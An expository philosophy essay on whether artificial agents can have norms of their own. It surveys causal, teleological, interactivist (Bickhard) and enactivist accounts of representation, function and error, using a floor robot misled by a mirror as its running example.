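# Whether artificial agents can have norms of their own, and why representation and meaning are said to need them

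## Norms, functions and the possibility of error

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a norm is any standard by which something can succeed or fail, or be correct or incorrect. Moral and social rules are norms in this sense, and so are the standards by which a diseased heart pumps badly or a belief is false. Whether artificial agents (robots, simulated organisms, trained AI systems) can have norms of their own is disputed. On one view, every standard that applies to a machine belongs to the people who design, use or interpret it. On another, the right kind of machine could have standards that apply to it regardless of what anyone else wants from it.

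Much of the dispute concerns representation. A state that represents the world can also misrepresent it, so a theory of representation has to explain what sets the standard of correctness. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that this standard must arise in the agent's own interactions with its surroundings. Others look for it in a history of selection, in how others interpret the agent, or in the practices of a community.

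When its battery runs low, a floor-cleaning robot steers toward a blinking lamp above its charger. This usually brings it to the charger, but one day someone leans a mirror against the opposite wall, and the robot steers toward the lamp's reflection and drives into the glass. Almost anyone watching would call this a mistake. Yet light reached the sensor, a signal reached the motors and the wheels turned, exactly as an engineer who knew about the mirror would have predicted. This raises the question of who or what makes it a mistake.

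### Being wrong and merely having a cause

A thermometer can show 15 degrees in a room at 20, a map can show a bridge where there is only a river, and a person can believe that it is raining on a dry day. Smoke cannot be wrong like this. If the smoke over a forest comes from a film crew's machine, it has a different cause, but it is not a false report of fire. The philosopher Paul Grice called the connection between smoke and fire natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that natural meaning never produces a falsehood. Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" can be false because it means the same thing whether she is ill or well.

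The content of a sentence, map or belief is what it represents as being the case, and this determines the conditions under which it is true. The truth norm is the standard by which a representation is correct or incorrect about the world. It applies to a representation only through its content. On a sunny, cold day, for example, the belief that it is sunny is true and the belief that it is hot is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that many philosophers consider the capacity to misrepresent essential to representation. In *Information and Content*, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen includes allowing for misrepresentation among three tests that any naturalistic theory of content must pass.

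Saying that representations are subject to norms does not imply that they have duties. "Normative" often suggests an "ought", so some philosophers worry about David Hume's warning against deriving what ought to be from what is. Those who trace content to biological functions usually reply that their norms are descriptive. In their view, calling a belief false or a kidney defective states a fact, and no instruction follows from that fact without further premises.

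A thermometer can be wrong about the temperature because people made it, and read it, to find out the temperature. Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, brought this out by comparing it with a coin in his pocket, which expands and contracts slightly with temperature. The coin's diameter tracks the air temperature when his body heat is constant, and his body heat when the air temperature is constant. Fodor saw no grounds for saying that the coin represents one of these and gives a wrong reading when the other interferes. A thermometer's mercury column is physically much like the coin, since its height depends on air pressure as well as temperature and the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge.

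Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A thermometer is about the temperature only because others use or interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived, as is that of maps, road signs and the percent sign. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right. Causal theorists of content credit human thoughts with original intentionality, because people can think about a percentage or a crossroads without first agreeing on what their thoughts stand for. A theory of original intentionality cannot appeal to somebody's intentions to explain why a state is about one thing and not another, because those intentions are themselves about things and would need the same explanation.

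### The correspondence account

The most direct way to meet this demand is to say that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Fodor knew of only two kinds of naturalistic theory, those that appeal to resemblance and those that appeal to causation, and he thought the first kind plainly false. Resemblance is symmetric, unlike representation. It also fails to pick out individuals, since a thought about this tiger is not about another tiger that looks just like it. Causation can pick out an individual, because only one of two identical tigers left these tracks.

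In its crudest form, the causal account holds that a state R represents the presence of an F if and only if the presence of an F is what always causes R. Suppose that a situation S is the truth condition of R because S causes R. Only a situation that obtains can cause anything, so S obtains and R is true. The relation that gives R its content therefore also guarantees that R is true, so the account cannot assign truth conditions to a false representation.

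Replacing causation with information does not help. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the most developed theory of this kind, defines information by conditional probability. As Cohen sets out the definition, a signal r carries the information that p, for a receiver with background knowledge k, when

P(p | r, k) = 1, while P(p | k) < 1.

If a signal meets this condition, p cannot be false. Correlations can be more or less reliable, as Fodor observed, but they cannot be incorrect, so correlation alone cannot explain misrepresentation.

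In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that correspondence between a state and the world cannot account for false representations. A theory of representation has to cover three conditions: a representation exists and is true, a representation exists and is false, and no representation exists. Correspondence covers only two of them. If the state corresponds to the world, a representation exists and is true, and if it does not, no representation exists that could be false.

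### A horse on a dark night

A natural response is to say that a state keeps its usual content even when something unusual triggers it. For example, someone might see a horse on a dark night and take it for a cow. The horse has triggered COW, the inner symbol that normally goes with cows. COW still means cow, so the person has made an error.

But the correspondence account gives no grounds for saying that COW means cow, because horses on dark nights cause it too. If a symbol means whatever reliably causes it, "cow or horse on a dark night" is the better candidate, since COW correlates more closely with that disjunction than with cows alone. The symbol then applies correctly to the horse. Any other apparent source of error, such as a cardboard cow or a bison in fog, joins the disjunction in the same way once it triggers the symbol. This is called the disjunction problem, and Fodor gave the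 best-known version of it in his 1984 paper.

Dretske tried to solve the disjunction problem by separating a learning period from later use. During learning, a teacher makes sure that only cows trigger the symbol COW, which fixes its content. If a horse triggers the symbol later, the symbol misrepresents the horse as a cow. Fodor objected that no principled line divides learning a symbol from using it, and that the proposal leaves no way for an innate representation to be false. His third objection, which he thought decisive, was that a horse on a dark night would also have triggered COW during learning if one had been there. Training therefore connected the symbol to cows or horses on dark nights, even if no horse ever appeared. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the pupil. But then the teacher's intention to reward responses to cows and only cows fixes the content,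 and intentions are among the things the theory was meant to explain.

Appealing to normal conditions raises a similar problem. On this view, COW means whatever causes it in good light and at a reasonable distance. That settles what the symbol means in good light, but it does not follow that the symbol keeps that meaning in the dark, where the error has to occur.

The same difficulty applies to the floor robot. Even on the day of the accident, the lamp causes the sensor's response, only by a longer path, so if the response represents its cause, it is correct. Giving the response a richer content, such as "charger straight ahead", does not solve the problem, because mirrors in the right position produce the response as dependably as chargers do, and the content widens to "charger or mirror straight ahead". Either way, the robot has made no mistake according to the correspondence account.

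### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own repair keeps the causal framework but holds that some causal links depend on others. If cows did not trigger the symbol COW, horses seen in poor light would not trigger it either, but cows would still trigger it even if nobody ever mistook a horse for a cow. The notes in Lancaster University's *Fodor* compare this with paging someone over a loudspeaker, which requires the person to have a name already, though naming someone does not require paging them.

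Stated exactly, one law depends asymmetrically on another when breaking the second would break the first, but breaking the first would leave the second in place. In Fodor's fullest version, from 1990, a symbol S has the property p as its content if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that instances of p cause S.
2. Some occurrences of S actually have instances of p as their cause.
3. For every other property q whose instances actually cause S, the law connecting q to S depends asymmetrically on the law connecting p to S.

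The dependence must hold at a single time. Otherwise, the theory would wrongly count some conditioned reflexes as thoughts. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, so the theory would treat the dog's salivation as a thought about food.

Bickhard's counterexample to Fodor comes from cell biology. A neurotransmitter docks on a receptor in a cell's surface and sets off activity inside the cell. A poison that mimics the neurotransmitter docks on the same receptor and sets off the same activity. The poison's effect depends on the neurotransmitter's but not the reverse, so the dependence is asymmetric, as Fodor requires. Yet the receptor has not falsely represented the poison as a neurotransmitter. The fault in the cell is at most an error of function.

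Fodor can reply that he offers his conditions only for symbols in a language of thought (an inner system of sentence-like states), and that a receptor is not such a symbol. But then something other than asymmetric dependence must explain what makes a state a symbol with some content or other. Bickhard also raises a doubt about states that plainly are symbols. The asymmetry singles out one causal link as basic, but he finds it unclear why the basic link should therefore be the correct one.

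Other critics ask what could bring such dependencies about. An electrode in the right place could trigger COW in a brain that had lost its connection with cows, so some causes of the symbol do not depend on cows at all. The theory also says that horses trigger COW only because cows do. The obvious explanation is that people mistake horses for cows, but that already assumes that COW means cow. It is hard to say how much damage these objections do. Cohen points out that nobody is sure how to evaluate the "if this law failed" conditionals on which the theory rests, and Fodor claimed only to have shown one way a symbol could have content, not how human symbols actually get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no generally accepted method for separating the causes that fix content from the rest without assuming meaning at some point.

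### Two senses of function

The poisoned cell suggests that we could also look for error in biological functions, since biologists often say that a part has failed to do its job. But biologists and philosophers use "function" in two senses, and only one allows for failure.

In the causal-role sense, which the philosopher Robert Cummins defended in 1975, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that an investigator wants to explain. If the investigator wants to explain how the body delivers oxygen, the heart's function is to pump blood. The same method can analyse how a part contributes to a disease. Because a causal-role function consists in what the part does or can do, a part that lacks the capacity lacks the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the case of a heart with a hole in its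 septum, which may circulate too little blood to sustain life. On Cummins's account, this heart lacks the function and so does not malfunction, a result he accepted.

In the other sense, something can have a function without performing it. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why a doctor calls the gland damaged. Accounts of this kind also try to distinguish functions from lucky side effects, such as noses holding up spectacles. A functional norm is the standard that such a function sets, and a part or activity can malfunction by falling short of it. The source of this standard is contested. One leading answer is the history of selection that gave a trait its "proper function", and another is the part's present contribution to maintaining the organism.

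A function of this second kind can allow for misrepresentation, which correspondence leaves out. Fodor imagined that tree rings were Mother Nature's calendar. She would make some rings properly and others badly, and wood-boring insects would leave marks that only look like rings. The badly made rings would still represent the tree's age, though incorrectly, because they would serve the same purpose as the good ones. Real tree rings serve no such purpose, and Fodor concluded that they represent age only through the interests of the people who count them.

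Authors rarely say which sense of "function" they mean. "Functionalism" in the philosophy of mind usually concerns causal roles. An engineer who calls a machine "functional" means it does what its designers wanted. Bickhard ties function to whatever helps a system persist. In a later paper, *The interactivist model* (2009), he treats function and representation as two basic forms of normativity, with representation emerging from a particular kind of function.

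A robot can also meet a functional norm without meeting a truth norm, and vice versa. Suppose the mirror had stood right beside the charger, so that the robot bounced off the glass and rolled onto the contacts. The robot would have recharged, as its function requires, even though its state misrepresented the charger's location (if the state represented anything). A robot could also head straight for the charger and fail to recharge because the contacts had corroded. Anyone who wants to explain truth in terms of function has to account for both cases.

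### Whose mistake?

People can easily confuse functional emergence with normative emergence in machines. Functional emergence is the appearance of an organisation or capacity that nobody specified in advance. It would occur if the robot had a learning program and, after a month, began to visit the charger before tackling the thick carpet, although no engineer had written such a routine. Normative emergence is the appearance of a standard of success and failure that belongs to the system itself. The new routine is no evidence of such a standard, since the engineers may still be the only ones for whom a flat battery counts as a failure.

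Bickhard makes a similar point about Cummins's example of a toy car that is steered through a maze by a slotted card. The slot matches the turns of the maze, and Cummins holds that the card represents the maze because of this match. But the card is correct only if the car is supposed to get through the maze, and the observer supplies that assumption. If the car were supposed to hit the wall at a certain point, the same card would be incorrect.

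The robot's collision fits this pattern. Its engineers built it to reach the charger, so by their standard it failed. If they had built an identical machine to find mirrors, the collision would have been a success. Adding a bumper switch that stopped the wheels would not by itself change this, although some philosophers think it matters a great deal whether a system can detect its errors without an outside observer. The mistake would be the robot's own only if some fact about the robot, its history or its interactions with the room still made the collision an error after the engineers changed their minds about what they wanted.

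## Interactivism: truth and falsity arise in an agent's own interactions

Interactivism, Bickhard's theory of representation, holds that an agent's most basic representations concern what it could do next and how that would turn out. They are false if it would turn out otherwise. When the mirror reflected the lamp's light onto the robot's sensor, the signal was the same as if the light had come straight from the lamp. The kind of difference that is central to interactivism came a few seconds later, when the robot reached the end of its run and no current flowed.

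Bickhard wants the standard of truth to arise without help from a designer or an observer, so he starts with physical processes that no one would say represent anything and adds one capacity at a time.

### From a candle flame to a bacterium

A rock can persist when left alone, and an atom stays as it is unless something hits it with enough energy to break it up. But a process far from thermodynamic equilibrium exists only while energy or matter flows through it, so it ends if it is cut off from its surroundings. Some of these processes are maintained entirely from outside, as when pumps feed chemicals into a vat to keep a reaction going.

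A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to keep burning. Its heat keeps the temperature above the point of combustion, melts the wax so that it can climb the wick, and vaporises it there so that it can burn. The rising air draws in oxygen and carries off waste gases. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintenant. But the flame cannot do anything different when the wax runs out.

In an example that Bickhard borrows from the psychologist Donald Campbell, a bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading toward more sugar and tumbles when it is heading toward less. Swimming helps keep it alive only in the first case, so switching between the two activities lets it go on maintaining itself as conditions change. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance. It requires some way of telling conditions apart, at least two ways of acting, and a switch that connects them. The switch must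 belong to a part of the cell that changes slowly enough to stay in place while the cell swims and tumbles.

Bickhard uses these steps to define function. A part or process serves a function if it helps a far-from-equilibrium system continue to exist. The function is relative to that system, so a parasite's heartbeat can serve the parasite and harm its host. Bickhard's example in *Interactive Knowing* is a passenger on a long flight, whose leg muscles serve a function by helping the blood to circulate, although evolution did not select them for doing this on aeroplanes. To allow for malfunction, he adds that a part has a function when other activities in the system depend on its doing something. Circulation depends on the heart's pumping, so a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping but is failing to perform it.

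It is unclear how much of a norm this provides. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, write that a system which contributes to its own maintenance has "a normative stake in its own existence", and they count a candle flame as such a system. Bickhard is more careful when he writes alone. He claims only that a system's existence makes a difference to how the world goes on and that contributions to that existence are functional relative to it, and he denies that the system must have an interest in its own existence. But a rock's existence also makes a difference to the world. The flame differs from the rock in needing upkeep, so the argument has to depend on that difference. Whether persistence can be a norm at all is a separate dispute, but the next steps make sense either way.

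### What an activity takes for granted

Swimming helps the bacterium only if there is more of the substance ahead and the substance is sugar. Bickhard uses the term "dynamic presuppositions" for the conditions under which an activity would make its contribution. The bacterium has no list of these conditions and does not check them. If an experimenter replaced the sugar with a substance that set off the same detectors but could not feed a cell, the bacterium would still swim up the gradient, and its swimming would falsely presuppose that the substance was sugar.

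When the bacterium starts to swim, it treats its surroundings as a place where swimming will help. Bickhard describes this as an implicit predication about the environment. The predication is true or false depending on whether the environment fits it.

In the bacterium, a detected condition simply triggers an activity. A frog may have two flies and a worm within reach while the shadow of a hawk passes overhead, and triggering alone cannot determine what it should do. Bickhard infers that something in the frog must indicate which interactions are available, so that the frog can select among them. These indications have presuppositions of their own, which are true or false whether or not the frog acts on the indications. If a fly is within reach, the frog's indication that it could flick its tongue and eat is true, even if the frog dives to escape the hawk instead.

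Allen and Bickhard distinguish success and failure from truth and falsity. An interaction succeeds if it turns out as the frog indicated and fails if it doesn't, and the frog can register the result. Truth and falsity apply to the implicit predication about the environment.

### The model in symbols

Bickhard states his model in words, but its core fits into a few symbols. Let E be the set of environments that an agent might be in, and let e be the one it is in now. A differentiation d is an internal state that some environments produce in the agent and others do not. After d, the agent indicates that an action a will yield an internal outcome o. The content of the indication is the set

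C(a, o) = {x in E : doing a in x yields o},

and the indication is true if and only if e belongs to C(a, o).

The differentiation d determines when the agent makes the indication, but it is not part of the indication's content, which a and o determine. An environment can therefore produce d without belonging to C(a, o), and the indication is then false. If d has not occurred, there is no indication. The model thus distinguishes a false representation from the absence of one, which the correspondence account could not do.

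For the floor robot, d is the sensor reading for a bright light ahead, a is driving toward the light, and o is a rise in voltage at the charging contacts. C(a, o) contains the rooms in which driving toward the light ends with a rise in voltage. The room with the mirror is not one of them, so the robot's indication is false. Widening the content to "charger or mirror" no longer removes the error, because a mirror can produce d as dependably as the charger's lamp does but cannot produce o.

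An onlooker would have guessed the content slightly wrong, because it doesn't involve lamps or chargers as such. If the contacts are corroded, the indication is false even when the charger is straight ahead. The indication is true if the robot bounces off a mirror and happens to land on the contacts, unless the robot also indicated a run without bumps.

Because the engineers chose o, the symbols don't settle whether this error is the robot's or theirs. According to Bickhard, an indication is normative for a system only because selecting interactions helps the system maintain itself, and a floor robot may not maintain itself in the required sense.

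### Contact and content

Sensors still matter in this theory, but they do not supply content. In Bickhard's example, an interaction can end in only two internal states, A and B. The final state places the agent's environment in one of two classes, those that lead to A and those that lead to B, without characterising either class. Bickhard calls this contact. Content arises when A leads the agent to indicate something further, such as that it could flick its tongue and eat.

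An eye that passively receives light is the limiting case of such an interaction, in which the agent produces no output. It too provides contact without content. Bickhard objects that standard theories of perception treat whatever a sensory state is in contact with as its content. They then have to say which of the state's many causes it represents, and correlation does not single one out. When someone sees a table, for example, the causes of the brain activity include events in the retina, the light, the table's surface, the table as it was yesterday, and the sunlight that grew the tree it came from.

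The robot's sensor reading is contact in this sense, whether the light comes from the lamp or the mirror. The correspondence account wrongly equates this reading with content.

### How a toy block is supposed to emerge

An indication that tongue-flicking will lead to eating falls far short of a representation of a fly, let alone of a piece of furniture. Bickhard tries to explain how agents represent objects by combining indications. Indications can branch, since several interactions may be possible at once, and they can form chains, as when opening the refrigerator makes it possible to get a drink. They are also conditional. Even with no fly in view, a frog is organised so that it would indicate a chance to eat if it detected one. Bickhard calls the resulting web of indications the agent's situation knowledge.

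His main example, a child's toy block, follows the psychologist Jean Piaget. The child can look at the block, turn it over, chew it or drop it. The child can get from any of these possibilities to all the others, for example by turning the block to see the back and turning it again to see the front. The cluster of possibilities also remains available through many changes. If the child puts the block in the toy box and goes into the next room, walking back and opening the box makes them all possible again. Crushing or burning the block destroys these possibilities. To represent the block is to have a cluster of indications that lead to one another and stay constant when the block is moved or put away, but not when it is crushed or burned.

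Seeing a block at a glance then means anticipating all this without doing it, and an agent that mistakes something else for a block has anticipated wrongly. Bickhard treats simpler perceptions the same way. When the eye moves along a straight edge, the pattern of stimulated receptors on the retina stays the same, whereas a curved edge would change it. Seeing an edge as straight means anticipating the constant pattern, even if the eye never moves along the edge.

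Webs of indications also help with the disjunction problem. A cardboard cow looks like a cow from the front, but not to someone who walks around it. A web is true only of environments that belong to all the sets C(a, o) involved, so each added indication excludes more look-alikes. A replica that passed every test the agent could make would still belong to all the sets. Interactivism therefore allows for a difference between a real block and a perfect substitute only if some further interaction would tell them apart.

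Bickhard accounts for abstract concepts by adding levels, in which one system interacts with another. A control routine that tries an action three times before giving up is an instance of the number three. A second system that interacted with this routine, much as the routine interacts with the world, could detect and represent that feature. He presents these cases as outlines, and claims only that the model is a candidate for explaining all representation. Beliefs about the remote past are harder to explain this way, because it is not obvious which interaction would go wrong if someone had a false belief about the weather on the day Caesar died.

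### Errors that the system can detect

According to Bickhard, a theory of representation must allow for error and also explain how an agent can sometimes detect its own errors without an outside observer. He calls this system-detectable error, and his main reason for requiring it is learning. If a toddler reaches for a block and misses, the miss can improve the next attempt only if something in the toddler registers it.

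According to an old sceptical argument, nobody can detect their own errors. To find out whether a representation is true, people would have to compare it with the world, but they have access to the world only through their representations, so they would be checking the representation against itself. Bickhard replies that an agent can avoid this comparison. The robot is prepared for outcome o, and it ends its run in some actual internal state. Both are states of the robot, so it can compare them without any further view of the room. If it did a and o did not follow, then e is not in C(a, o).

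Such a check is fallible. A wheel may have slipped, so that the robot never did a, or the voltage sensor may have failed, so that o occurred undetected. Even from a reliable check, the robot can learn only that some presupposition was false, not which one. It would have to try something else to find out whether the problem was the contacts or the direction of travel.

Bickhard concludes that learning must work by variation and selection. The agent has to try new ways of interacting and abandon those that fail, because the world does not put content into a passive mind. This also gives him an answer to Fodor, who argued that models of learning only describe how we test and combine representations we already have, so the basic ones must be innate. Bickhard replies that no representations existed shortly after the Big Bang, so some process must have produced the first ones. Fodor gives no reason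 why a brain could not produce new ones in a similar way.

Some philosophers turn Bickhard's demand into a strict condition, that a state is a representation for a system only if the system can detect errors in its use. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, an article in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that nothing motivates this condition and that it excludes representations proposed to explain visual illusions. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system apparently makes an error that it cannot detect.

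The strength of this objection to Bickhard depends on which system must detect the error. The person with the ruler has found it, even though the visual system may be unable to. In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard also asks only that errors be detectable "potentially and fallibly", and only by sufficiently complex creatures. The objection is stronger against his claim elsewhere that content must be accessible to a system to be content for that system.

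In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski agree that error detection matters, but they attribute less to simple organisms. They note that a feedback loop can correct a system without being sensitive to what any of the system's states represent, so movement up a chemical gradient may involve no representation. They argue that learning from mistakes does involve representation, because the learner's growing accuracy explains its growing success. If they are right, a functional norm applies to Bickhard's bacterium when it swims, but a truth norm does not.

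Even the frog is a doubtful case. Bielecka and Miłkowski quote Fodor's remark that frogs have no way of telling flies from pellets. Whether a pellet makes the frog's indication false depends on which outcome, o, the frog indicates. If o is merely swallowing something, a pellet makes the indication true. If o includes the later effects of a meal, a pellet makes it false, but the frog may have no way to connect those effects with its choice of target.

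Bielecka and Miłkowski suggest that a more complex controller could monitor the accuracy of its model of the world by checking it against several sources of feedback. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* similarly defends error detection through coherence checks and combines it with teleosemantics, the theory that content depends on biological functions. *I err therefore I think* (2019), the summary of a book on misrepresentation, adopts Bickhard's idea of system-detectable error and also places it within teleosemantics. So one can accept Bickhard's demand and still look for the source of the norm in a history of selection.

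### Three requirements on content

Bickhard proposes three requirements that any theory of representation should meet. Content must be internally related to the state that has it, accessible to the system, and normative for the system.

"Internally related" is a term from logic and does not mean inside the agent's body. A glass on a table is externally related to the table, because it would be the same glass if someone picked it up. An arc of a circle is internally related to the circle's centre, because it could not be that arc with a different centre. The three dots that stand for S in Morse code are externally related to the letter, and the code works only for people who already know the dots, the letters and how they pair up.

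Natural correlations have the same problem. The number of neutrinos that physicists count in a mine carries information about fusion in the sun, but only for someone who already knows about neutrinos and fusion. If all mental content were externally related to its bearers, every representation would need an interpreter, whose representations would need another interpreter, and so on without end.

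Bickhard argues that indications need no interpreter, because an indication that interaction a will yield outcome o is necessarily true in exactly those environments where a yields o. The notation supports his argument, since a and o determine C(a, o), the set of those environments, given how the world works.

Accessibility is less straightforward. Bickhard uses this requirement against theories on which content depends on things an organism cannot consult, such as its ancestors' history of selection or Fodor's asymmetric dependencies. But dynamic presuppositions are implicit, as he stresses. The robot's controls contain a and o but no list of the rooms in C(a, o). The robot can detect whether the outcome occurred, which is enough to correct an error, but it does not have access to the whole content.

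Bickhard argues that content is normative for a system because selecting interactions helps the system maintain itself. This explanation depends on the earlier claim that contributions to persistence are normative, and an analysis of truth conditions alone cannot establish that claim.

### Closure and functional norms

Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas (2009), in *Towards the naturalization of agency based on an interactivist account of autonomy*, try to show how such a norm could operate inside an agent. They use two concepts from the philosopher John Collier, one of which is process closure. A system has process closure if its internal processes depend on and sustain one another, controlling the flow of matter and energy so that the system stays viable. They regard this as insufficient for genuine agency because a system with process closure alone can react to its surroundings but cannot develop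 new functions to deal with unforeseen conditions.

A system with interaction closure also maintains itself through its environment. The internal results of its interactions help maintain the processes that produce those interactions. When a bacterium swims toward sugar, for example, the sugar supplies energy for more swimming. Arnellos and colleagues call an interaction functional if the system can integrate it into its organisation in a way that contributes to self-maintenance, and dysfunctional if it fails to contribute or does damage.

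On this account, functional norms are internal constructions that assign binary values to the system's processes or interactions, in effect marking them as good or bad for the system's maintenance. These values need not be explicit. In more autonomous agents, the norms can apply to more abstract matters, and the agent often cannot tell immediately whether it has satisfied them, so it relies on its anticipations.

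Arnellos and colleagues use a different test of error from Bickhard's basic one. Bickhard says a frog detects an error when an interaction does not go as indicated. In Arnellos and colleagues' account, the system evaluates its content by how it contributes to the system's autonomy. The two tests can give different results. Suppose an animal anticipates a sweet taste from a berry and gets it, but the berry is poisonous. The interaction went as indicated but harmed the animal. If the animal has a norm that marks sweet things as good, the error is in the norm itself. A norm that the agent constructed can be mistaken in this way only if some further standard applies to it. That standard could be self-maintenance, but then the agent did not construct its most basic norm.

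### Kim's case against emergence

Interactivism implies that norms and representations came into existence in a universe that once had neither. Bickhard therefore tries to refute two arguments that seem to show this is impossible.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that anything genuinely emergent must have causal power of its own rather than being a mere by-product. But if the smallest constituents of the world already cause everything that happens, any power at a higher level is redundant. If a higher level does add a power of its own, then physics at the smallest scale leaves out some causes, which most naturalists reject.

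Bickhard thinks this argument is valid but rests on a false picture of the world as made of particles. On that picture, point particles have no organisation, and organisation is only the setting in which they act, so it can have no causal power. But he holds that, according to quantum field theory, there are no particles, only processes in fields. These processes look like particles because they come in whole-number steps, as the waves on a guitar string do. A process always has some organisation, and its causal power depends on that organisation, so new organisation can bring new causal power.

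Bickhard rejects the view that only organisation at the quantum scale has causal power and that everything larger is a by-product. He argues that no scale marks such a boundary, since quantum effects also depend on large-scale organisation, as in superconductors.

This reply works against a version of Kim's argument that depends on particles, but the argument can be restated without them. Suppose a complete description of the quantum fields includes every relation within them, and the fields' state and the laws of physics determine what happens next. A defender of Kim can then ask what a frog's organisation adds. One answer is that it adds nothing, because the organisation is identical with part of what the description covers. In that case the organisation has causal power, but hardly a new one.

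Interactivism may not need more than this. A flame's convection draws in oxygen whichever metaphysics is correct, and the definition of C(a, o) does not refer to particles or fields. Bickhard's reply to Kim also applies to every kind of emergence, including superconductivity, so even if it succeeds, it gives no reason to think that any emergent power is normative.

### Deriving norms from facts

The other argument goes back to Hume's warning about "is" and "ought". On the usual reconstruction, premises that state only facts contain no normative terms. A valid argument could introduce such a term into its conclusion only by defining it with terms already available. Replacing the term with its definition would then leave a conclusion that states only facts.

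Bickhard objects that not every definition permits this replacement. The mathematician David Hilbert's axioms for geometry define points and lines only through the relations between them, such as that any two points determine a line. Whatever stands in these relations satisfies the axioms. Such implicit definitions provide no phrase that could replace "line".

Logicians' standard reason for setting this point aside is Beth's theorem, which concerns first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". By this theorem, if a set of axioms defines a term implicitly, by fixing exactly what it applies to given what the other terms apply to, then the term also has an explicit definition. Bickhard replies that the two definitions need only agree on what the term applies to, and that implicit definition is more powerful than explicit definition in some other settings, such as when only finite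 structures count.

He is right about finite structures. For example, suppose the only relation we can mention in describing finite queues is "is ahead of". We can introduce the term "red" by requiring that the first person be red and that exactly one of any two neighbours be red. In every queue, these rules make exactly the people in odd-numbered places red. Yet no first-order formula that uses only "is ahead of" picks out those places in every finite queue.

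But "red", as defined here, is no more normative than "is ahead of". A term can be purely factual even if it can't be translated into the old vocabulary. Suppose someone introduces "good for" with the axiom that whatever contributes to a system's persistence is good for it. The factual relation of contributing to persistence satisfies this axiom, so someone can accept the axiom and still doubt that the relation is a norm. If the axiom is instead that the system ought to persist, the norm is already a premise.

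Bickhard concedes that his point about implicit definition "does not demonstrate how to derive norms from facts". It rebuts one argument that the derivation is impossible, but leaves the derivation to his account of self-maintenance. Hume's warning applies only if the norms in that account are supposed to prescribe what a system ought to do, rather than merely describe it. In that case, neither the appeal to logic nor the appeal to quantum field theory shows how to derive them from facts.

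## Enactivism: living organisation sets its own norms

Bickhard grounds norms in self-maintenance, and even a candle flame maintains itself. Enactivists hold that a system has norms of its own only if it also has the organisation of a living thing, with parts that produce one another and a whole that must keep acting to exist. Enactivism entered cognitive science with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. On their view, an organism's own activity brings about, or "enacts", a world in which some things matter to it, rather than copying a ready-made world into its head.

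### Natural purposes

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant contrasted organisms with artefacts. The parts of a watch fit together as they do because the watchmaker had an idea of the watch before making it. The watch's purpose is extrinsic, because it lies in the maker's plans. A tree has no maker, and its parts help to sustain one another. The leaves feed the trunk and roots, which supply the leaves with water. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose and described it as both cause and effect of itself.

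Kant did not think that science could use this idea. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, attribute this to his view that scientific explanation runs only from the parts to the whole. On that view, we can speak of purposes in nature only by a remote analogy with human reason. Enactivists keep Kant's description of organisms but hold that science can use it.

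The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem approached norms through medicine. He held that whether a condition is pathological depends on the individual organism, not on whether the condition departs from the population average. He also distinguished following a norm from establishing one, and held that organisms do both. The floor robot follows a norm when it heads for its charger at low voltage, but its engineers established that norm.

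*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) draws on Kant to explain how an organism could establish a norm. Kant looked for norms in the conditions that make something possible. If everyone lied all the time, nobody could communicate, so truthfulness is a norm for speakers. Likewise, certain processes must run for an organism to exist, and this sets a standard for them. But this "must" is conditional: a cell must take in food if it is to survive, just as a bridge's cables must hold if the bridge is to stand. Nobody concludes that the bridge has norms of its own, so the argument needs some further difference between cells and bridges.

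The philosopher Hans Jonas traced the difference between organisms and artefacts to metabolism. A bridge keeps the same steel, but an organism constantly replaces its matter, so only its form persists, and only while the organism is active. Jonas concluded that "to be" is the organism's intrinsic goal. He called its situation "needful freedom" because an organism is free of any particular piece of matter but always needs more.

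Jonas developed this view partly against the early cyberneticians. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that one can interpret as directed to some final state. Barandiaran and Moreno recount Jonas's objections in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*. By that definition, every machine has the purpose of wearing out, because that is its final state. When a faulty machine swings wildly around its target, nothing in the machine makes this a failure, whereas a patient whose movements go wrong in a similar way is distressed.

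The cyberneticians could answer the objection about wearing out. A machine with negative feedback corrects its departures from a target, but no machine steers itself back towards decay when something delays it. This distinguishes targets from states that a machine merely ends up in, but it does not settle whose targets they are. The comparison with the patient relies on distress, which a bacterium may not feel, so it does not show that simple organisms have goals.

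### Autopoiesis and the norm of survival

In the 1970s the biologist Humberto Maturana and his student Varela gave the idea of self-production a more exact form, which they called autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which in turn keep the network going and set it apart from its surroundings as a unit. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this kind of organisation with a schematic cell that runs on three reactions:

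A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food that enters from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that joins others of its kind to form the membrane. The reactions add up to A + F → 2A + M + W. Each turn of the cycle therefore produces one more A than it uses, which can make up for losses. It also produces M for the membrane, which holds the chemicals together.

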